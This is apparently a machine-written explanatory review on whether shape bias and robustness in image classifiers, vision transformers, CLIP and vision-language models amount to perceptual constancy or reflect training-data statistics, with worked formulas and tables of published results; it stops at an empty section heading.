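# Shape bias and robustness in large vision models: perceptual constancy or dataset statistics?

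## What perceptual constancy is, and which networks are compared

A dinner plate projects a circle onto the retina of someone looking straight down at it. For someone seated at the table, it projects an ellipse, which gets flatter as the viewer's head gets lower. When the plate is slanted 60 degrees away from facing the eye, its image is about half as high as it is wide. People see a round plate in all these cases. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy, and it extends well beyond shape. Cohen's *Perceptual Constancy* describes a coffee cup that looks uniform in colour though part of it is in shadow, and a voice that sounds equally loud from one metre away and from across the room.

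The proximal stimulus is whatever reaches the sensor, such as the ellipse on the retina or the pixel values given to an image-recognition program. A distal property, such as the plate's roundness, belongs to the object itself and stays the same while the ellipse changes. Perceptual constancy is the capacity to represent a distal property as the same while the proximal stimulus varies.

Researchers now compare computer vision with human vision on abilities closely related to perceptual constancy. Image-recognition networks learn from large collections of photographs to name what a picture contains. Early networks seemed to rely more on texture, such as fur or brickwork, than on shape, and they failed when images changed in ways people hardly notice. Larger and newer networks come much closer to people on tests of shape bias (how often a model goes by shape when it conflicts with texture) and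 robustness (how well a model's accuracy holds up when images change). Whether that improvement has anything to do with constancy, such as seeing a tilted plate as round, depends on what constancy requires and how the networks work.

### Burge's definition

Much of the recent philosophical debate starts from Tyler Burge's definition in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). Burge, as quoted in Green's *Structure Constancy*, defines constancies as capacities "systematically to represent a particular or an attribute as the same" despite large variations in what the sense organs register. The plate is a particular and its roundness is an attribute.

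Green distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of "as the same." On the weak reading, the perceiver only has to attribute roundness to the plate both when seeing it from above and when seeing it from the chair. On the strong reading, the perceiver must also represent the shape as shared or retained between the two views. An image classifier processes each photograph separately and retains nothing from the previous one, so the weak reading is the fair standard for it.

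Even the weak reading is hard to satisfy, because the image alone does not determine both an object's shape and its slant. An oval dish facing the viewer can project the same ellipse as a slanted round plate. *The cost of aiming for the best answers* notes that a trapezoid on the retina may likewise come from a slanted rectangle or a real trapezoid, and that which interpretation is reasonable depends on how likely each object is. Burge calls this ambiguity the underdetermination problem.

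Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, explain how Burge thinks visual systems handle ambiguous retinal images. A square table produces a different retinal image from every corner of the room, and a table of some other shape could have produced each of those images. The visual system transforms the image, without any reasoning by the perceiver, according to lawlike patterns that Burge calls formation principles. These favour causes that are common in the animal's surroundings. Tables that change shape as one walks around them are very rare, so the transformation in effect discounts them. The same process goes wrong in unusual surroundings such as the Ames room, which has skewed walls but looks rectangular through a peephole, so the people inside look like giants or dwarfs.

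Burge bases his larger argument on this possibility of error. In *Reply to Block* (2014), he writes that the earliest states of a visual system correlate with features of the environment and have the function of doing so, but have no accuracy conditions, meaning that nothing would make them correct or incorrect. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge argues that describing a thermostat as accurate about the temperature would not help explain the thermostat. He thinks perceptual states are different because nobody can explain them without mentioning what they are about and whether they get it right.

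Scientists once thought that certain cells in the frog's retina triggered feeding whenever a small dark spot moved across it. Later experiments, which Adams and Maher cite, found that frogs usually ignore small retinal spots cast by large, distant objects but respond to large spots cast by small, nearby ones. The response follows the object's real size, which makes it a simple example of constancy. Burge holds that a state that tracks a distal property in this way, meaning a property of the object rather than of the retinal image, represents that property and can misrepresent it, so representation begins with such states. He holds that constancy is certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that it is also necessary. Adams and Maher deny that it is sufficient, and other philosophers draw the limits of constancy differently. Burge was writing about animals, so applying his account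 to a trained network requires further argument.

### Constancy and invariance

A system is invariant when it gives the same output for different inputs, whatever the reason. For example, a program is invariant if it outputs "plate" for every photograph of a plate, whether the plate is seen from above, from the side or half in shadow. The program could do this without representing the plate's roundness or slant, if it had learned from thousands of pictures of plates at all angles to tie each kind of image to the same word.

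Three scenes separate the two capacities:

| Scene | Outline in the image | Output of a classifier with an invariant label | What a system with shape constancy represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round plate facing the viewer | Circle | "plate" | Round, facing |
| Round plate slanted by 60 degrees | Ellipse | "plate" | Round, slanted |
| Oval plate facing the viewer | Ellipse | "plate" | Oval, facing |

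The classifier is always right, but it gives the round plate and the oval one the same label, so its output carries no information about whether a plate is round or oval. A system with constancy has to distinguish the two scenes that share an outline, which requires other cues, such as shading, surface texture, motion or the surrounding scene. The shared label doesn't prove that constancy is missing, though, because a network might represent the slant in its inner layers and discard it only at the last step, when it chooses a label.

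Human perceptual constancy preserves the difference between views. Cohen stresses that people can tell the penny seen head on from the penny seen at an angle, even while both look round, and takes this as a reason to reject the textbook description of constancy as an unchanging response. Cohen also describes a colour vision experiment by Arend and Reeves that supports this view, in which people adjusted a coloured patch under one light until it matched a patch under another. They made large adjustments when asked to match hue and saturation, but very small ones when asked to make the patches look cut from the same piece of paper. They could therefore use either the light reaching the eye or the colour of the surface, depending on the instructions. A network that had merely become insensitive to lighting could not switch between the two in this way.

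Human constancy is also imperfect, so psychologists measure it as a matter of degree. In the set-up in *What contributes to our perception of the Shepard Tabletop Illusion?*, people look through a peephole into a dark box at a glowing five-centimetre square that can tilt to various angles. The measure is how much its perceived shape changes with the tilt. Reviewing older research, *How small changes to one eye's retinal image can transform the perceived shape of a very familiar object* reports a lawful relation between perceived slant and perceived shape, but little evidence of perfect constancy in any particular viewing situation. A fairer test of a network is therefore whether its estimate of the shape stays closer to the plate than to the ellipse, and whether shape and slant vary together as they should, rather than whether it recovers the plate's shape exactly.

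### From pixels to a label

An image network receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, the grid contains 150,528 numbers. The network has to turn them into a single word from a fixed list.

A convolutional network, or CNN, does this with small filters. A filter three pixels wide and three high has 27 weights, one for each of the nine positions in each of the three colours. The network lays the filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each pixel value by its weight and adds up the products. The sum is high where the local pattern matches the filter, for example at a vertical edge. The network then moves the filter to the next spot and repeats the calculation. It applies many filters this way, and each produces a map of where its pattern occurs. After each round of filtering, the network applies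 a simple function, typically one that sets negative values to zero.

The next layer runs new filters over these maps, so it can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in a corner. Between some layers the network shrinks the maps. At the end it typically averages each map into one number, and a final layer uses a weighted sum of these numbers to score each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, photograph after photograph, to make the correct class more probable.

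Each step of a CNN is local. A value in the first layer depends on a square of 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second layer on 5 by 5, and one in the third on 7 by 7. If the network didn't shrink its feature maps, it would need 112 such layers before one value could depend on the full width of the image. Shrinking the maps reduces that number, but the network still needs many layers to combine information from the left and right rims of a plate that fills the picture.

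*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which first cuts an image into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The network multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position in the image. It puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the image and collects the information on which the final answer depends.

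The patches exchange information through self-attention. From each vector the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all patches, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. The patch then receives the average of all the values, weighted accordingly. In symbols, with the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of the matrices **q**, **k** and **v**:

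$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\mathbf{v}$$

Here $D_h$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector, and the entry of $A$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$. The formula does not include the distance between patches, so even in the first layer a patch on the left rim of the plate can draw on a patch on the right rim if their query and key match. Position matters only through how the network has learned to use the place-marking vectors.

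A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, and a small network within the layer then processes each vector. The smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After the last layer, a classifier computes the scores from the class token, much as in a CNN.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far apart the linked patches were and found that, even in the lowest layers, some heads spread their weights over most of the image while others linked mainly nearby patches. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, confirmed this mixture by averaging over 5,000 images. They also compared the heads of the first layer with the early layers of ResNet, a widely used family of CNNs. The local heads computed features similar to the CNN's, and the similarity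 fell steadily as the distance between linked patches grew. The long-range links therefore change what the early layers compute, but this does not show that the network uses them to trace the outline of a plate. They could just as well help it register that two distant parts of the image have the same texture. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) makes the related point that attention can imitate a convolution but does not have to.

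### ImageNet, pre-training and fine-tuning

Most of these networks were trained or tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. It has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds and household objects. A larger version, ImageNet-21k, has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. Google's in-house collection, JFT, has 303 million images in 18,000 classes.

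It is now standard practice to train a network on a large collection of images (pre-training) and then adapt it to a smaller one (fine-tuning). In the ViT experiments, the researchers fine-tune a network by replacing its final layer, which scores the old classes, with a new layer that has an output for each new class and weights that start at zero. They then train the whole network on the new images, and it keeps much of what it learned before. A robustness test of a network pre-trained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet therefore measures the effects of both sets of images.

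Vision transformers depend heavily on the larger set. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training images too closely), they scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. When pre-trained on subsets of JFT, one small ViT did much worse than ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN of similar speed, with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. The largest ViT reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet after pre-training on all of JFT.

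Dosovitskiy and colleagues' explanation is that a CNN has useful assumptions built in, such as that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. A ViT has to learn almost all of this from examples. Consistent with this, Raghu and colleagues found that large ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not learn to use short-range attention in their early layers, while the same architectures did with JFT.

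This makes many comparisons between the two designs hard to interpret. The best-known vision transformers differ from the older CNNs in architecture, but they were also trained on far more photographs. If such a ViT is more humanlike than an ImageNet-trained ResNet, the cause may be attention or the extra images. Only a comparison that holds the training data fixed can separate the two effects.

### CLIP and the contrastive loss

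CLIP changes the kind of training data as well as the amount. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet, without anyone assigning the images to classes. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each.

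One network, a CNN or a ViT, turns images into vectors, and another, a transformer, turns texts into vectors of the same length. Training adjusts both together so that an image and its caption get vectors that point in similar directions. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.

Suppose a training batch holds three pairs: photographs of a dog, a plate and a bicycle, each with its caption. The two networks produce three image vectors and three text vectors, and hence nine cosines. Early in training they might look like this (the values are invented):

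| | Dog caption | Plate caption | Bicycle caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Plate photo | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Bicycle photo | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The correct pairs lie on the diagonal. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $N$ for the number of pairs, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} \;-\; \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

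The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in cosine affect these probabilities. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07.

For the dog photo, dividing the cosines by 0.07 gives 4.29, 2.86 and 1.43. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 72.7, 17.4 and 4.2. The dog caption therefore gets a probability of 72.7 / 94.3, or 0.77, which gives a loss of 0.26. Every row and column of this made-up table contains the same three values, so the loss for the whole batch is also 0.26. Blind guessing would give a loss of 1.10. Training lowers the loss by raising the cosines on the diagonal and lowering the other six.

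The real batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes the task far harder. Several of the captions will probably involve dogs, so the image vector has to encode what distinguishes this dog's picture from the others, such as its breed, the beach behind it, or perhaps the fact that the picture is a pencil sketch. Which details the loss rewards depends on what people write in captions. Captions seldom mention that a plate slants by 60 degrees, so the loss does little to directly reward representing the slant. CLIP may still represent it if that helps it to recognise the plate.

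Once trained, CLIP can classify images without further training on the classes, a procedure called zero-shot classification. To choose between dogs, plates and bicycles, one writes "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a plate" and "a photo of a bicycle", runs the three texts through the text network and picks the text whose vector has the highest cosine with the image vector. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by putting the class name into such a sentence instead of using it alone, and by a further 3.5 points by averaging over 80 different sentences. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained.

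Many vision-language models (VLMs) combine an image network trained this way with a language model to answer questions about pictures. Researchers can ask a VLM whether the plate is round or oval and how far it slants, whereas an ImageNet classifier can only label it a plate.

CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, so its ImageNet score cannot come from having memorised which backgrounds or textures go with each of the 1,000 classes. But its 400 million training images must include many dogs, plates and bicycles, seen from many angles and in varied light, in snapshots, drawings and advertisements. The more humanlike scores of recent models on tests of shape and robustness therefore have two possible explanations. The models may have acquired constancies, in which case something inside them continues to represent the plate as round while its ellipse in the image changes, and would be wrong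 if it represented an oval dish the same way. Or they may have learned from such a wide range of images that nearly every test image resembles a training image that was paired with the right word. Both explanations predict higher scores on most of the usual tests. Their predictions differ for images unlike any in the training data, and for properties that a class label leaves out, such as the slant of the plate.

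## Shape bias and how far size, language training and transformers raise it

The most widely used of these tests sets an object's shape against its texture. A picture might have the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and a network's answer indicates which of the two influenced it more. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images and showed them to people and networks. Most later studies of shape bias reuse the same images, so their scores look directly comparable, though differences in procedure can affect the scores considerably.

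### The cue-conflict experiment

CNNs could still recognize objects in images that kept the objects' texture but not their overall shape, and networks that could use only small patches of an image reached high accuracy on ImageNet. These results did not fit the common view at the time, which was that CNNs combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole objects such as cars.

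Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories were five animals (cats, dogs, birds, bears and elephants), five vehicles (cars, trucks, bicycles, boats and airplanes) and six household objects (chairs, clocks, bottles, knives, ovens and keyboards). They also made greyscale, silhouette and edge-only versions. People and networks recognised almost all of the colour and greyscale pictures, but the networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edges. A network could fail on silhouettes because they have no texture or because they look unlike the photographs in ImageNet, so the result is hard to interpret.

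Cue-conflict images reduce this problem because they still have a rich texture, but one from a different kind of object. The researchers made them with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. The technique measures both pictures with a trained CNN. The values in the CNN's deeper layers depend on which patterns occur where in a picture, while the correlations between its feature maps depend on which patterns occur together, regardless of position. A program gradually adjusts the pixels of a new image until its layer values resemble those of the cat photograph and its correlations resemble those of the elephant skin.

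The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. Those for animals were mostly patches of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object side by side, such as bottles. The researchers used only object and texture pictures that all four networks had classified correctly as separate images, so a network that answered "elephant" had also recognised the original cat.

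Each person saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 300 milliseconds, then visual noise for 200 milliseconds. The noise was meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, since the networks process an image in a single pass. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there were no right or wrong answers. Across the study's nine experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials. The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which the researchers grouped into the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

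When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. Among CNNs trained on ImageNet, the figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

To find out whether the architecture or the training images caused the texture bias, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Texture then no longer helped to predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, which makes it less likely that the network had merely learned the quirks of one method.

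A modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the correct class in its top five predictions 70.0% of the time on ordinary ImageNet. This fell to 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the stylised version. Small patches of texture are therefore enough to do fairly well on ImageNet, so training on it does little to favour features that are harder to learn. The same architecture's shape bias can rise from 22% to 81% when only the training images change, which shows that shape bias depends at least partly on dataset statistics.

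### Which answers the score leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio of two counts:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of images for which the answer matches the shape, and $n_t$ is the number for which it matches the texture. All other answers are not counted. If a network gives the shape category for 30 of 100 images, the texture category for 10 and something unrelated for 60, its shape bias is 30/40, or 75%. A network with 75 shape answers, 25 texture answers and no others also gets 75%, though it recognised far more images. A program that guessed at random among the 16 categories would score about 50%.

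In practice, many answers are omitted. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard ResNet-50 on 1,200 images, after leaving out the 80 whose shape and texture belong to the same category. The network matched one of the two cues on 67.33% of the images, with a shape bias of 22.3%. That works out at 180 shape answers, 628 texture answers and 392 that matched neither, so about a third of its answers had no effect on its score.

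The images may also not separate shape from texture cleanly. For example, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) includes pictures in which the supposed texture also contains recognisable outlines.

### Architecture and data in a comparison of 52 models

By 2021 there were many alternatives to the standard CNN. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Ninety people classified the same images in 85,120 trials, seeing each image for 200 milliseconds. Five sets contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and stylised images. The other 12 contained photographs with a graded or simple change, such as blur, noise, low contrast, false colours or rotation.

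On the cue-conflict images, vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs, but no model matched people. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an algorithm has changed slightly to cause mistakes, also raised shape bias. Across five versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, shape bias rose steadily with the strength of the adversarial training. The version with the strongest adversarial training had one of the highest scores in the study, even though it was not a transformer and was trained without captions or extra photographs.

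Yet these networks became worse at handling ordinary distortions. Accuracy over the 17 sets fell from 54.5% without adversarial training to 50.1% with the strongest adversarial training. Rotating the image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. A high shape bias therefore does not guarantee that a network will recognise an object when its image is distorted or simply rotated.

Extra training data had the largest effect on accuracy. The table gives a few of Geirhos and colleagues' results. The last column, error consistency, measures how closely the images a model gets wrong match those a person gets wrong.

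| Model | Training images | Accuracy over the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL version) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 1.3 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ViT-L, with more data | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP, with a ViT-B/32 image network | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
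| Noisy Student, a CNN | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the gain of almost 12 percentage points must come from the training, which differed in both method and number of images. The best transformer and several other models trained on large datasets were more accurate than people. However, people saw each picture only briefly and might have done better with more time.

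To separate these influences, the researchers fitted regression models to all 52 results. Training on more data than ImageNet had a strong effect on accuracy (p < 0.00000001). Being a transformer had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.86), although the benefit of more data depended on the architecture. Larger datasets and transformers both had significant positive effects on error consistency.

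This analysis is limited evidence about transformers because only six of the 52 models used one, and the regression grouped together all datasets larger than ImageNet, from 14 million images to 940 million. The regression also modelled accuracy and error consistency, not shape bias, so it cannot show how much of the transformers' higher shape bias came from attention rather than other differences between the models.

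### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still work very differently. If a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 sketches correctly, they may fail on the same 20 or on 20 different ones. Counting how often both are right or both are wrong is the simplest way to compare them, but two accurate observers will often agree just because both are usually right.

Error consistency corrects for this. If $p_h$ is the person's accuracy and $p_m$ the model's, two observers who erred independently would agree on a share of the images equal to

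$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_h\,p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m)$$

Error consistency compares this with the agreement that actually occurred, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$E = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If the person and the network are both 80% accurate, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. Suppose each makes 20 errors on 100 sketches, and 10 of those errors are on the same sketches. They are then both wrong on 10 sketches and both right on 70, so they agree on 80%. Error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.375. It would be 0 if they shared only four errors and 1 if they shared all 20.

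By this measure, more accurate models made more humanlike errors on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and low-pass (blurred) images, but not on the other 12 sets. On sketches, CLIP and the SWSL models agreed with people almost as closely as two people agreed with each other.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that people were more accurate than models on the five sets and less accurate on the 12. This may explain the difference between the two groups, though the study did not test it. When a model is less accurate than people, it improves mostly by recognising images that people already recognise, which brings its errors closer to theirs. If it is already more accurate, further improvement often means recognising images that people get wrong. Missing or contradictory texture alone does not explain the difference, since the stylised images, which are among the 12, also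 remove or contradict texture.

Models also shared many errors, including models with quite different architectures. The researchers suspected that models trained on similar images learn similar shortcuts, meaning features that predict the right label in those images but do not define the object. If so, changing the training images should alter a model's errors more than changing its architecture.

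On edge drawings, a standard ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different CNN trained on the same photographs, but only 0.10 with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. On sketches, the values were 0.74 and 0.44. On silhouettes they were close, at 0.71 and 0.67. In most cases, a network's mistakes depended more on its training pictures than on which of these two architectures it had.

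### Why CLIP stood out

Of the 52 models, CLIP had the most humanlike pattern of errors, with an error consistency of 0.281, though it was not the most accurate. It differed from a standard CNN in its 400 million training images, its use of captions instead of class labels, its contrastive loss and its transformer image network. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out which of these differences mattered.

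A large amount of data was probably not enough by itself. Noisy Student had 300 million training images and the highest accuracy in the study, but its error consistency was only 0.169, below that of a plain ResNet-50. The comparison with CLIP is imperfect because Noisy Student learned from labels that another network generated, whereas CLIP learned from text that people put on the web.

Another possibility was that CLIP had benefited from better labels, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. The researchers used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained new ResNet-50s on the new labels. One learned only CLIP's top choice for each image, and another learned the probability CLIP assigned to every class. Neither was noticeably more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50.

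The contrastive loss was not sufficient either. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network had the same kind of training but did poorly on most of the altered images. The researchers concluded that the loss and the architecture together have an effect that neither has alone. That conclusion is based on very few models and doesn't explain what the combination does. Later experiments have examined more closely whether the content of CLIP's training images causes its robustness.

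### ViT-22B and the effect of resolution

Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer, provides a test of what size can do without captions. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) trained it on about four billion images from an extended version of JFT. A partly automatic process had assigned the images labels from a hierarchy of 30,000 classes. The researchers then fine-tuned three versions of the network on ImageNet, for images of 224, 384 and 560 pixels on each side.

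The version for 384 pixels had a shape bias of 87%, then the highest on record for a vision model, compared with 96% for people. The score was about 78% at 224 pixels and 84% at 560, so it rose and then fell as the images got larger. All three versions share the same pre-training, so changing the size of the input images, along with fine-tuning for that size, can shift the score by about nine points.

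ViT-22B learned from class labels alone, so a network does not need captions to reach a high shape bias. It had far more parameters and training images than earlier models, so the experiment does not show which of the two was responsible. Language may still help. Gavrikov and colleagues note that the only known models at the human level are text-to-image generators turned into classifiers. One way to turn a generator into a classifier is to add noise to a picture and check which class name best helps the generator remove it. Google's generator Imagen, used this way, had a shape bias of 98.7%, slightly above that of people.

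No single version of ViT-22B came closest to people on every measure. Dehghani and colleagues found that the 224-pixel version was the most accurate on the 17 sets of altered images, the 384-pixel version came closest to human accuracy, and the 560-pixel version made the most humanlike errors. They also tested whether distances between the network's internal representations matched people's judgements of how similar two images look. A version adapted to 64-by-64-pixel images scored 64.9, much lower than earlier networks trained only on ImageNet, while an untrained copy of ViT-22B scored 62.3. A network can therefore match people's answers on cue-conflict images even when its internal representations are a poor match for their similarity judgements.

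### Conflicting scores for CLIP

CLIP's reported shape bias varies widely between versions. The version with a ViT-B/32 image network, used in the 2021 comparison, scored about 80%. Gavrikov and colleagues tested several other versions and found scores of about 60% for the larger ViT-L/14 and 21% for the ResNet-50 version.

The next table converts some of their percentages into numbers of answers on the 1,200 images. The zero-shot CLIP models used only the class name as the text for each category. The two EVA models are later, larger networks trained in the same way as CLIP.

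| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 180 | 628 | 392 | 22.3% |
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 179 | 683 | 338 | 20.8% |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 347 | 417 | 436 | 45.4% |
| CLIP with ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 601 | 404 | 195 | 59.8% |
| CLIP with ViT-L/14, 336 pixels, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 319 | 674 | 207 | 32.1% |
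| EVA02-CLIP-E/14+, 5 billion parameters | 646 | 388 | 166 | 62.5% |
| EVA02-CLIP-8B, 8 billion parameters, 448 pixels | 600 | 460 | 140 | 56.6% |

The type of image network, or backbone, makes the largest difference. ResNet-50 gave about as many shape answers with CLIP training as with ordinary ImageNet training (179 against 180), but more texture answers. The CLIP-trained ViT-L/14 gave more than three times as many shape answers as the CLIP-trained ResNet-50. This is strong evidence that captions and a contrastive loss do not produce a shape bias by themselves, but weaker evidence that attention is the cause, since ViT-L/14 is also much larger than ResNet-50.

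ViT-B/32 scores higher than ViT-L/14 even though it is smaller, and patch size may contribute to the difference. ViT-B/32 first reduces each patch of 32 by 32 pixels from 3,072 numbers to 768, which must discard some fine detail. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels holds only 588 numbers, so ViT-L/14 need not discard any. Texture depends more on fine detail than an outline does. But the two models also differ in size, so these results do not isolate the effect of patch size.

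The wording of the text matters much less. ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels scored 59.8% with the class name alone, 60.6% with "a photo of a" in front of it, and 61.5% with an average over 80 different sentences. Across the models, wording changed the score by at most about three points. Resolution also had little effect on ViT-L/14, which scored 61.0% at 224 pixels and 61.5% at 336 with the 80 sentences. The contrast with ViT-22B suggests that a resolution correction that works for one model would not work for another.

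In the table, fine-tuning ViT-L/14 on ImageNet nearly halves the number of shape answers and adds 270 texture answers, while the number of unrelated answers hardly changes. The network still recognises something in these images about as often, but it relies on texture more, possibly because training on ImageNet involves telling apart many similar classes, such as dog breeds, for which coat and colouring are useful.

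*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) found the same tendency in a larger sample of 84 CLIP models without fine-tuning and 44 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The models tended to favour shape, but less so after fine-tuning. ViT-22B, however, still had a shape bias of 87% after fine-tuning on the same dataset. It differs from the CLIP models in size, pre-training and the details of fine-tuning, and any of these might explain why its shape bias stayed high.

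The source of the original training images also matters. Tu and colleagues tested CLIP models on photographs that annotators had marked as showing an object with an unusual shape. At the same overall accuracy, models trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web, did better on these photographs than models trained on OpenAI's collection, but worse on photographs with unusual poses or backgrounds. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and two billion LAION images all followed the same trend, so the difference came from the source of the images rather than their number. These results are accuracies on natural photographs, not shape-bias scores, but they suggest that CLIP models trained on different data may use shape differently.

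The two EVA models illustrate why a larger CLIP model can have a lower shape bias. The 8-billion-parameter model gave 46 fewer shape answers and 72 more texture answers than the 5-billion-parameter one, so its shape bias was lower even though it matched one of the two cues on more images (1,060 against 1,034). CLIP trains a network to match pictures with their captions, and ordinary photographs do not force it to favour shape or texture because the two do not conflict. A larger network can become better at using both, and its score then depends on which improves more. Since the models also differ in resolution and training, the comparison cannot establish that size caused the drop.

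### Changing the answer with a prompt

Gavrikov and colleagues asked a range of vision-language models (VLMs), "Which option best describes the image?", and listed the 16 categories. The models' shape bias ranged from 47.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4V to 73.8% for one version of InstructBLIP, a research model. Asking for a short description instead made little difference on average. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to the VLMs of late 2026.

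Most of the models use a CLIP-like image network, so 11 of them could be compared with their own image network working alone. The full model's shape bias ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher than the image network's. Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Adding a language model can therefore change shape bias, but it does not reliably raise it.

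The researchers next asked for "the primary shape in the image" or "the primary texture in the image". Asking for texture usually had the larger effect. They also had another language model write new prompts and improve them using the test results. This moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 from its usual 68% down to 49% or up to 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. The search used the test images themselves, so it shows that such prompts exist but not that they would work equally well on new images.

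The prompt cannot add anything to the image, so the image network must pass on information about both shape and texture. However, the language model puts almost all of its probability on one answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the two most probable answers in only 17.7% of cases. The final answer to a cue-conflict image therefore omits some of what the network has extracted from it, much as a network might represent a plate's slant in its inner layers and discard it at the last step.

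People, too, can only partly follow such instructions. In a control experiment from the original 2018 study, people told to ignore shape and report texture still had a shape bias of about 70%. They resemble the observers in Arend and Reeves's colour experiment, who could match either the light or the surface depending on the instructions. The colour task is closer to constancy, though, because it contrasts a property of the surface with the light that reaches the eye, while shape and texture both belong to the object.

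Changing the image affects shape bias much more than changing the prompt. LLaVA-NeXT 7B had a shape bias of 59% on normal images. With the same network, the figure fell to 8.4% when researchers cut the images into small patches and shuffled them, and rose to 89.5% when they added strong random noise, which destroys fine texture. Accuracy fell in both cases, but shape bias doesn't directly reflect this because it ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture.

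### What language adds during training

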